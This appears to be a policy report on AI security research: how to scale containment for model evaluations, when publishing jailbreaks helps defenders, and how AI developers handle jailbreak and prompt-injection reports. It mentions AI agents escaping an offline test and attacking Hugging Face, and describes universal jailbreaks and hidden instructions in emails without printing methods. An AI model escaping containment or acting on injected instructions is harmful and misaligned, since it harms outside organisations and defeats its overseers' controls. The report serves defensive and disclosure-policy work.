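A text-only test has little need for containment because the model can't act on anything. The model can still produce dangerous information, so a team looking for biological jailbreaks should restrict who sees the answers, though a project that only checks for rude replies doesn't need to.

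The online test should also begin with a small batch of runs that somebody watches. At the incident rate in AISI's July evaluation, ten watched runs would probably have exposed the problem before the rest began.

The team should reconsider these grades whenever the model, its tools or its network access changes. An offline test of a very capable agent with its safeguards off may need most of the controls in the last column, since OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

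Suppose five people plan 40 text-only tests, eight offline tests and two online tests over three months (all numbers in this example are invented). Light controls take an hour per test, medium controls a day and full controls five days. With only light controls, an offline test has a 1% chance of a serious accident and an online test a 20% chance. Medium controls prevent 90% of the offline accidents, and full controls prevent all of the offline accidents and 90% of the online ones. Each accident stops all five people for 45 working days, a loss of 225 person-days.

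| Rule | Days spent on controls | Expected accidents | Days lost to accidents, on average | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light controls for every test | 6 | 0.48 | 108 | 114 |
| Full controls for every test | 250 | 0.04 | 9 | 259 |
| Controls matched to each test | 23 | 0.048 | 11 | 34 |

The team has about 325 working days in three months. Full controls for everything would use more than three-quarters of them, mostly on chatbot tests that couldn't cause this kind of accident. With light controls, the team would have roughly one accident every six months. Matching the controls to each test prevents nearly as many accidents as the strictest rule and uses less than a tenth of the time.

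The result doesn't depend much on the length of the pause. If an accident stopped only half the team's work, the team would still lose about 60 days under the light rule, compared with 28 under matched controls. The light rule would save time overall only if accident rates were less than about a sixth of those assumed, or roughly 3% for an online test. Even then, the time saved wouldn't account for any harm to people outside the test.

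## When does publishing an attack help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a working attack on a model lets other researchers and developers prepare a defence, but criminals can read it too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine which group gains more.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed two objections from computer security, that criminals would build their own version anyway and that defenders have to study an attack to stop it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show how easy this was. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether arguments that work for software flaws also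 work for AI. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out benefits such as scientific progress, so publishing could still be worthwhile even when it makes security somewhat worse.

### What attackers gain

Publishing an attack gives attackers little help if they would have learned of it anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Researchers sometimes also argue for publishing because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that argument because every group could use it to excuse itself. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

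Other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year, or about 1% in 60 days, according to an estimate in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how language models are changing the search for such flaws. This is evidence against Shevlane and Dafoe's view that attackers are quite likely to find software flaws independently. The rate may rise as more people search with AI, and Gray Swan's injection contest suggests it may be much higher for attacks on models.

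Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Using a universal jailbreak may take little more than copying it, but the model's answer may not be enough to do harm. A scammer can send a fraudulent email as written, but making a pathogen still requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Defensive research can help attackers too, because an explanation of how a classifier recognises dangerous requests may show them how to evade it.

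The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the published knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what the researchers publish. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that anyone who could find the attack could also use it, so the share of attackers who gain is the share who could use it minus the share who would have found it anyway.

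| Attacker | Would find it anyway | Could use a general description | Gain from the description | Could use a ready-made attack | Gain from the ready-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Skilled criminal | 10% | 60% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| State-backed team | 90% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Publishing a ready-made attack helps almost every beginner, even if, as critics of secrecy often point out, a hostile government could find the attack itself. There are probably far more beginners than state-backed teams. A universal jailbreak for the best-defended models costs so much to develop that publishing one could help a wide range of attackers who couldn't have paid for the work themselves.

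### What defenders gain

Defenders gain little from a warning about a danger everybody already knows about. A warning helps them more when there are many hidden flaws and nobody knows which ones matter, or when it brings in people who weren't already working on the problem.

Publishing an attack can bring more people into defense, but that helps only if they can do something useful. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness or whether the weakness is part of the system's basic design, and whether defenders can detect the attack in time. Some knowledge helps only one side, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which could help someone make a nuclear weapon but not build a better bunker.

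A fix must then reach the systems that need it. A company can change its own website immediately, but replacing the locks in thousands of buildings takes years. Fixing software is usually closer to changing a website, because developers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Even so, Lbath and colleagues cite research in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. In large companies, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

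### When a faster fix is worth more attacks

Suppose a secret flaw does 10 units of harm a day, and the developer will take 60 days to find and fix it. Publishing the flaw would raise the harm to 25 units a day but cut the time to a fix to 20 days.

| What the researcher does | Harm per day | Days until the fix | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Publishes at once | 25 | 20 | 500 |
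| Publishes at once, and more attackers use it | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Publishes at once, but the fix takes longer | 25 | 24 | 600 |
| Tells only the developer, which fixes it quickly | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Tells only the developer, which is slow | 10 | 50 | 500 |

Publishing prevents 100 units of harm compared with silence, but that benefit would disappear if the daily harm after publication reached 30 units. More generally, if publication brings the fix in a third of the time, it reduces total harm as long as it less than triples the daily harm.

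Reporting the attack privately to the developer is better than either option if the developer acts quickly. Publishing at once would be better only if the developer would take more than 50 days to act on a private report, so researchers often attach a deadline.

If defenders cannot develop a fix, publishing the attack adds 15 units of harm per day and has no benefit. After 60 days, the total harm is 1,500 units, compared with 600 without publication.

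The result can also reverse if the fix misses some systems. Suppose a tenth of systems never get the fix, and attackers who know about the flaw keep exploiting them. Over 180 days, publishing leads to 900 units of harm and silence leads to 720. Publishing does less harm than silence only if the fix reaches more than about 96% of systems. That threshold may be lower in practice, because attackers can study a fix to learn what it repaired. If they learned as much from the fix released on day 60 as they would have from publication, the two choices would do equal harm at 90%.

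### Is AI different from software?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue tentatively that openness helps security less in AI than in computer security, and that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI can exploit social habits. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people trust a familiar voice, and a software update can't change that.

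Software that detects fakes may not solve the problem. In tests of Grover, a model built to generate fake news, articles that had already passed a detector were harder to catch, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Detecting a fake voice might also require monitoring private calls. And where the main defender is a large technology company, it may be able to discover the attack without a publication.

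In these examples, people use AI to attack somebody else. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI product itself, and a developer can sometimes fix it much like a flaw in ordinary software. So whether openness helps defenders less depends on who can change the model.

### A hosted model that its developer can fix

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so a fix reaches every user at once without anyone having to install it. Fixes spread more easily for hosted models than for most software, which counts against Shevlane and Dafoe's general claim.

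But central control also reduces the benefit of publishing an attack. When researchers publish a flaw in widely used software, thousands of administrators can install the patch or take precautions. When they publish a jailbreak for a hosted model, only the developer can change the safeguards, and a private report would have given it all the information it needed.

Publication can still help if a developer ignores reports, or if other companies' models share the weakness. Researchers could also tell those companies privately, if they know whom to contact. A general description would often be enough to warn everyone else.

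A quick fix may also be incomplete. A developer could block the exact wording of a published jailbreak while other versions of the same idea still work. In the example, publication would then add 25 units of harm a day without bringing the full benefit on day 20. Broader blocking might stop more attacks but would also block more legitimate requests.

### An open-weight model that nobody can recall

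Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model adds little to the harm attackers do each day, because they can remove the model's safeguards instead. Publication may help the developer improve its next release, and companies that use the model in their products can add a classifier to detect the jailbreak.

Attacks on agents are different. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on an open-weight model, and an attacker hides instructions in a message. The company wants the model's safeguards to work and the attacker can't remove them, so a published attack could increase the harm considerably. The model's developer can't make every company install a better version. If even one in ten didn't install it, publishing the attack could do more harm than keeping it secret, as in the example above.

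Open-weight models also affect how long a jailbreak for a closed model should stay secret. Once attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, they no longer need the jailbreak.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model that matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

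Cyber ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general index in 2026, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model was further behind on Epoch's cyber index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

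| Who measured it, in 2026 | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, from January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, summer | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, November | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |

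AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capabilities, so the gap has narrowed. On some tasks, it can nearly disappear. Lbath and colleagues report a test by Anthropic in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 developed complete browser attacks in 12% of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners four months earlier, succeeded in 14%.

These figures may make the strongest open-weight models sound easier to use than they are. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the best overall. An attacker could rent access instead, but the company running the model might notice the misuse. The figures in the table also don't measure biological ability, so they can't show when a biological jailbreak stops mattering.

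In the earlier example of a flaw with no fix, publication adds 15 units of harm a day. If attackers could download an equally capable model 120 days after the closed model's release, keeping the flaw secret for all 120 days would prevent 1,800 units of harm. If the closed model had already been out for 90 days, secrecy would prevent only 450 units over the remaining 30 days. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for the newest models.

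Earlier access to capable open-weight models also changes what defenders can do. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, in The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. His objection also applies to published attacks, because a hospital will probably take longer than a gang to act on one, even if both read about it on the same day.

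### A weakness with no known full fix

Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of locks in many large buildings, where one master key opens every door. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how somebody with an ordinary key could work out the master key. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the whole system with locks that had no master key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Researchers in his field were expected to publish, but the owners of these locks couldn't fix them with a software update.

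Indirect prompt injection may be the closest equivalent for AI agents, since Gray Swan's contestants kept finding successful attacks. A full fix may still be possible, but fixing attacks one at a time seems unlikely to achieve it. Training or design can help a lot, because some models in the contest resisted attacks far better than others.

A partial defence can make publication worthwhile if it works well enough. In the example, suppose publication leads developers to a defence after 20 days that reduces the harm from 25 units a day to 5. The extra attacks in those 20 days do 300 units of harm. After that, harm is 5 units a day lower than the 10 expected under silence, so it takes another 60 days to make up the difference. If the defence reduced the harm only to 12 units a day, publication would never make up the difference, because daily harm would still be higher than under silence.

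Defenders can often take precautions without seeing a working attack. For example, a company that knows hidden instructions are a serious risk can stop an agent from reading untrusted web pages while the agent has access to private records.

Researchers can therefore share different parts of their work with different people. Shevlane and Dafoe list options for what to release, from basic findings to complete tools, and suggest preparing defensive tools to release alongside the research. They also warn that withholding the code won't keep an attack from beginners for long if other people build tools from the paper. A researcher who publishes only the idea has to consider how hard it would be for someone else to work out the missing steps.

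### What happened after people published software flaws

Computer security has decades of experience with publishing flaws. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) tried to measure how publication affects attacks. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attacks on 328 flaws during nine short periods in 2002 and 2003.

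Attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until somebody published the flaws, then fell rapidly. Attacks also decreased after a patch repaired a flaw that people already knew about, but when a patch repaired an unpublished flaw, they rose sharply before gradually declining. The patch may have shown attackers where to look before many users had installed it.

These results don't fit the assumption that publication always raises daily harm. But the evidence on secret flaws is weak, since only 38 of the 328 flaws were secret at the start and only five of them by the end. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and a count of attempts doesn't measure damage.

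Mitra and Ransbotham found clearer harm from publishing at once. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed to a limited group. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached more of the possible targets. The total number of attacks didn't change, but an early attack can do more damage because fewer systems have the fix.

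The effect was stronger in periods when people reported many flaws, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. That is worrying because reports more than doubled in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 entries in the main public list of software flaws from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

Paying researchers to report privately seems to avoid much of the harm from publishing attacks. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey studied two years of security alerts and found that attacks spread less widely and were attempted less often when researchers sold their findings through software vulnerability markets. This supports bug bounties for AI models, although a bounty run by one developer may not work the same way as these markets.

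Publication also affects how quickly companies act. Arora and colleagues describe earlier research in which early disclosure led software vendors to release patches sooner. They also cite a formal model in which a limited period of secrecy did better than either permanent secrecy or instant disclosure, because the prospect of publication gave the vendor a reason to hurry. That policy is close to the private report in the table, which results in 200 units of harm.

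Vendors have not become noticeably faster at fixing flaws since AI systems began finding them. Lbath and colleagues studied a sample of 1,417 reports handled by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to vendors, and found that the median fix took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The programme gives vendors 120 days, which suggests that many of them work to the deadline. Google's Chrome team was faster, with medians of 36 to 45 days in 2026.

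Known attacks come sooner than that. Among flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median delay from publication to listing was two to five days in every year since 2022. CISA listed about a quarter of them by the day of publication, so those attackers evidently didn't need the announcement. For the rest, a vendor that started work only after publication would usually have been too late.

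The review, a preprint, found no clear change in this delay either. The gap between a patch and an attack may have shortened without showing up in its findings. Mandiant, a security company, put the average gap at 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and five days in 2023. It estimated that by 2025 attacks came a week before the patch. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview used public patches to create working browser attacks within hours. Developers of hosted models have an advantage because they can change their safeguards without releasing a patch for attackers to analyze.

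### Do criminals use published jailbreaks?

None of these studies measured what happened after somebody published a jailbreak. They show that attackers respond to information about software flaws, but a jailbreak is worth using only if the model then helps with something harmful. The 25 units a day in the example could be far too high or far too low, depending on the jailbreak.

The evidence on criminal use of AI is also limited. Lbath and colleagues report that attackers have used AI agents in real incidents, but found no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to these agents. These attackers might have used a published jailbreak, found their own, or used an open-weight model that didn't need one.

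Developers' threat reports, which describe misuse they have detected, could help to separate these cases, but the reports would need to include where offenders got their jailbreaks and whether the attempts worked. Even then, published jailbreaks would probably appear more important than they are, because developers can recognise wording they have already read more easily than a private method they have never seen.

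A stronger test would compare attempts to use the attack before and after publication. A developer could search its logs for the published method, count how often it succeeded and check what those users did next. It would also have to distinguish criminals from curious users and researchers repeating the result. This could work for hosted models, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with it on their own computers.

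## How are flaws in AI models reported, and where does reporting fail?

In the earlier example, telling only the developer did the least harm, as long as the developer acted quickly. Private reports work only if the developer has a channel for them and someone reads them. Software companies developed such channels over decades of argument with researchers, and AI companies have copied only some of them.

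### How software security settled on deadlines

A researcher who found a software flaw once had to choose between telling only the vendor, which might take years to write a fix, and publishing immediately, which would also alert attackers. Supporters of full disclosure argued that secrecy mostly protected vendors' reputations, while vendors replied that publication helped criminals.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher accepts an embargo, a limited period of secrecy, and the vendor gives up the power to keep the flaw secret for ever. An intermediary can help if the two don't trust each other or if several companies have the same flaw. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has acted as an intermediary since 1988. It takes in reports, works with the affected vendors on fixes and then publishes advisories (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure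 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*).

By convention, the embargo usually lasts 90 or 120 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days, and the Zero Day Initiative gives them 120. Longpre and colleagues also had 90 days in mind for AI research.

An embargo makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw before it ends, and some software maintainers now doubt this. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and so to stop handling such flaws in secret. Alan Coopersmith replied that other maintainers who were also receiving large numbers of reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. If they are right, the low rediscovery rates that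 researchers measured in the past are a poor guide to flaws found with language models.

### A jailbreak report that got no answer

Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, in October 2025. The table compares his account with the usual steps for reporting a software flaw.

| Step | Usual practice for software | What happened |
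|---|---|---|
| Finding the channel | The vendor publishes an address or form | The company's bounty excluded flaws in its models and gave a separate email address for them |
| Reporting | The researcher explains the flaw and shows that it works | Barton-Cooper sent screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon |
| Reply | A person confirms receipt and assesses the flaw | He got an automated reply |
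| Fix | The vendor repairs the flaw and the researcher may check the repair | Nobody told him whether there was a fix |
| Publication | Both sides agree on a date and publish details | In August 2026, he and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI described the report publicly but not the method |

SpaceXAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him, but its later model, Grok 4.5, still had others. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's testers found 448 universal jailbreaks in that model by combining publicly documented techniques.

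Barton-Cooper had no contract with SpaceXAI. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls such research "third-party", as distinct from a developer's own tests and tests it pays for. A third-party researcher doesn't have a named person to call, as a contracted evaluator does, and has to rely on what the company puts on its website. Gleave's organisation tests unreleased models for many developers. He says they listen to its reports, but even so they dispute how serious the flaws are and don't promise to act.

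### Why jailbreaks don't fit the software rules

A jailbreak may work on some requests and fail on others, whereas a software flaw usually either lets an attacker in or doesn't. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 required answers to all five of its questions. An attack that got answers to four of the five would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's standard but only a partial success by OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* offers a smaller reward for partial success, at the company's discretion.

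The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what other tools attackers have. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing models and tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak that scores highly on this measure now could therefore score zero in two years, even if nobody fixes it, because attackers could have better tools by then. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

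One jailbreak can work on several companies' models, which makes it hard to decide when an embargo should end. Suppose five developers have the same weakness, and each has an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of the others. The chance that all five have fixed it by then is 33%. A researcher who publishes on day 90 will therefore probably expose at least one developer's users, but waiting for all five keeps the public uninformed until the slowest developer has fixed it.

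Reporting is also harder when a flaw appears in an app that runs on another company's model, because the researcher may not know which model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that app companies either pass reports on to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use. A universal jailbreak can affect every customer who builds on a model, and a report is hard to keep private if all of them are warned. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, asks what the embargo should look like in that case.

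A jailbreak may work again after a fix, either because the fix missed other versions of the same idea or because the developer released a new model without the old protection. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is one reason it doesn't run a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer may be able to block one class quickly but always have more classes to block.

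It's also hard to show that a fix has worked. A software engineer can rerun the old attack and see whether it fails, but an AI model may answer differently each time, and somebody has to judge whether each answer is harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used a group of language models as judges and checked their ratings against human judgements. The models rated 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful.

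Suppose a developer used these judges to check a repair on 100 answers. The judges would flag about 38 answers after a perfect repair and about 42 if ten answers were still harmful, so the developer couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. The error rate on typical answers was probably lower, because the judges flagged fewer than a fifth of the answers to jailbreak attempts in the benchmark as a whole. But a newly reported jailbreak is likely to produce the strange, disguised answers that are hardest for judges to classify.

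### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues made the most thorough survey of reporting policies. They searched bounty platforms and company websites for the policies of 264 AI companies, both app makers and model developers, listed by the market research firm Gartner. They found 168 documents, which they tracked until August 2025.

Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36% of the AI companies they studied. Another 8% gave only a contact address, 16% had a reporting policy but paid nothing, and 40% ran a paid bounty. The 64% with any channel is a smaller share than the 72% of Fortune 100 companies, the largest in America by revenue, that run bounties. Many of the AI companies are young, and the researchers suggest that these companies put growth ahead of security processes.

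Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. Just 11 policies addressed jailbreaking, of which three (27%) put it in scope and eight excluded it. With so few policies addressing it, we can't use the 27% to estimate how many AI companies would accept a jailbreak report.

Companies were much more willing to accept reports of prompt injection, which was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it. An injection attack can expose another customer's data, so it looks like an ordinary security flaw. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That reasoning works only if the user is the person who needs protection, and someone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon could hurt other people.

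Other companies gave practical reasons. Meta excluded problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded flaws that it can't fix directly. Bounty staff need some way to decide which reports deserve money, but these tests favour the flaws that most resemble software bugs, regardless of how much harm they cause.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three types:

| Type | Companies | How they treat AI flaws |
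|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Tell researchers which AI flaws they accept, or where else to send them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept security reports but have not updated their own policies for AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no channel (96 companies) or refuse all reports about AI (7) |

Google and Meta are among the nine companies rated most supportive, or "proactive", in the study because they explain their rules for AI flaws in detail, even though those rules exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI is in a less supportive group because its main bounty programme had people report problems with model behaviour through a separate form, which offered no reward. OpenAI also had a paid programme for biological jailbreaks at the time, but the study could not measure private programmes.

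Companies may also accept reports of AI flaws even if their policies don't mention such flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. A researcher couldn't have known in advance that Cursor would accept a report of it.

The policies also leave out many of the problems that occur in public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overstates how common the problems that journalists notice are. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least collect and track such reports, even if their bounties don't cover all of these problems.

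### What the largest developers offer

In 2023 the leading American developers promised the US government that they would set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who reported weaknesses, including "unsafe behaviors". *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting going?* was an early check on these promises and similar ones made in Britain. It contrasted the companies' reporting channels with their press contacts, which its author had all found within minutes.

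By August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a real way to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Gleave's organisation may benefit if developers take outside testing more seriously, but the terms in this table come mostly from the companies' own rules.

| Developer | Jailbreaks accepted | Payment | May the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological ones, from approved applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | No, a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
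| Anthropic, weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, from approved applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, from anyone | No | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
| Google | Excluded from its bounty; users can flag an answer inside the product | No | No agreed process |
| Meta | Excluded from its bounty | No | No agreed process |
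| SpaceXAI | Excluded from its bounty; separate email address | No | No agreed process |

Anthropic opened its cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak report. Researchers in that programme are also allowed to tell other developers whose models have the same flaw. Anthropic's permission is less clear for weapons jailbreaks, although one that works on several models could do even more harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. Another possible reason is that even a vague hint about a biological jailbreak could be dangerous, but that wouldn't justify failing to tell another affected developer.

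Google's feedback buttons are a poor substitute for a reporting programme. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label one bad answer but couldn't explain the method that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. An engineer who receives only the answer may block it and leave the method working.

OpenAI's *Safety bug bounty* is open to the public, but it excludes policy bypasses without demonstrable harm, such as getting a model to be rude. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A serious jailbreak could lead directly to harm and still not qualify, because nobody knows of a single step that would fix it. Its finder would then have to apply to the private biology programme, which is an option only if the jailbreak concerns biology.

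The confidentiality agreements keep a working biological jailbreak away from attackers until the developer has fixed it. Both private programmes also keep findings secret after the fix works, which is harder to justify. Developers have another motive for secrecy, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Some researchers avoid the programmes because of the agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought signing one was "a lot to ask".

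Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from accepting reports. A developer that acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak creates a record that a victim's lawyer could later use to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as a reason developers don't respond, but they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report because of it. Developers might also fail to respond because they have too few staff to handle reports.

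There is also little public record of fixed jailbreaks. When a company fixes a flaw in ordinary software, the flaw often gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public list. OpenAI generally assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its own servers, where its hosted models run. Customers can use the numbers to see which software on their computers needs updating. They don't have to update a hosted model themselves, but without a public record, outsiders can't count the flaws or see how long the fixes took.

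AI developers take on the researcher's role when their models find flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI published a policy for this in June 2025, and its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said that such a policy would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. Under the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI tells the vendor or maintainer about flaws that its staff or AI agents find in commercial and open-source code. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, researchers also check the flaws and help to write patches before they disclose anything. This matters to maintainers such as Stanley, who have too many reports and too few people to deal with them.

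Mindgard, a security company, gives the responsible organisation a chance to fix a flaw under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, but it also calls public disclosure vital. OpenAI's terms for its biology programme are stricter because they set no date when participants may publish.

### Between silence and full release

A researcher can publish part of a finding, or show different people different parts.

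| What the researcher does | Who benefits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announces only that a jailbreak exists | Users and officials learn that a safeguard failed | Nobody can check the claim, and attackers know where to look |
| Describes the weakness but withholds the prompts | Other developers can test for it | Skilled attackers may work out the rest |
| Shows vetted researchers everything | Independent experts can check the result | Somebody leaks it, or the vetting excludes good critics |
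| Publishes details after a delay | Researchers can eventually learn from the attack | The fix fails, or another model is still vulnerable |
| Publishes totals across many models | The public sees how common the problem is | Buyers can't tell which model is weak |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to combine several of these. Participants in a private programme would keep dangerous answers and full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a deadline had passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Without the deadline, a developer could postpone publication indefinitely by saying that the fix wasn't finished.

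MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, has had to decide how much to reveal about many models at once. Under an earlier version of its benchmarking policy, MLCommons aimed to give developers a practice test and notice before including their systems. The June 2026 version sets out when MLCommons notifies developers, when they may decline publication and whether it names the systems it leaves out. For the first full jailbreak benchmark, a developer could decline only if the model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking. All eight models were open-weight, and none had such a restriction.

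Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They published an overall score for each model, and results for each kind of harm averaged across all eight models. For example, unsafe answers about weapons of mass destruction and similar weapons rose from 3.65% to 17.85% when testers used jailbreaks. They withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks. Withholding the prompts also makes the benchmark harder to cheat, because developers can't train a model to refuse prompts they haven't seen.

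MLCommons also withheld each model's results for particular harms, partly because the judges made so many errors. Child-safety experts said such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so MLCommons expects to publish each model's results for that harm once it can give margins of error. For weapons, it expects to keep publishing only the averages.

FAR.AI, by contrast, named Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the weak models in its tests. Naming them helps customers avoid those models and puts pressure on the two companies, but it also helps attackers choose targets. It probably helped attackers only a little, since FAR.AI estimated that a search costing less than $300 would find a jailbreak for either model. If a model took months to break, naming the type of attack that worked might save an attacker much more work.

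MLCommons makes its full evidence available only to authorised auditors and researchers, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can check its results. So far, though, the review of its attacks that Maple and colleagues mention came from one of its member organisations. A review by a critic with no connection to MLCommons would better test whether controlled access works.

### Does a vendor that ignores reports lose its claim to secrecy?

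In software security, a researcher who hears nothing for 90 days will often publish the details. The argument for doing the same with jailbreaks is that researchers stay quiet in exchange for the vendor working on a fix, and a vendor that does no work hasn't done its part. Further silence leaves customers and officials believing in a safeguard that doesn't work. It also teaches vendors that they can ignore reports without consequence, whereas the threat of publication has made software vendors release patches sooner.

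But the embargo also protects the public, who had no part in the agreement. If a jailbreak helps somebody build a chemical weapon, the harm to the victims is just as great when the developer was negligent. Publishing the method wouldn't help the public protect itself, since only the developer can change a hosted model's safeguards. The method may also work on models from developers that never received the report. And a developer that doesn't reply isn't always negligent, because the email may have been lost or an overworked employee may have fixed the flaw without replying.

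The arguments for publication mostly justify revealing that the flaw exists and that the vendor didn't respond. A vendor that has had a fair chance to respond can't reasonably expect researchers to hide that it didn't. Whether to reveal the method should depend on what the jailbreak makes the model do. Publishing a method that only makes a chatbot swear does little harm, even if the vendor never fixes it. But if the method gets the model to help with weapons, the researcher should keep it from the public for as long as it works, however badly the vendor has behaved.

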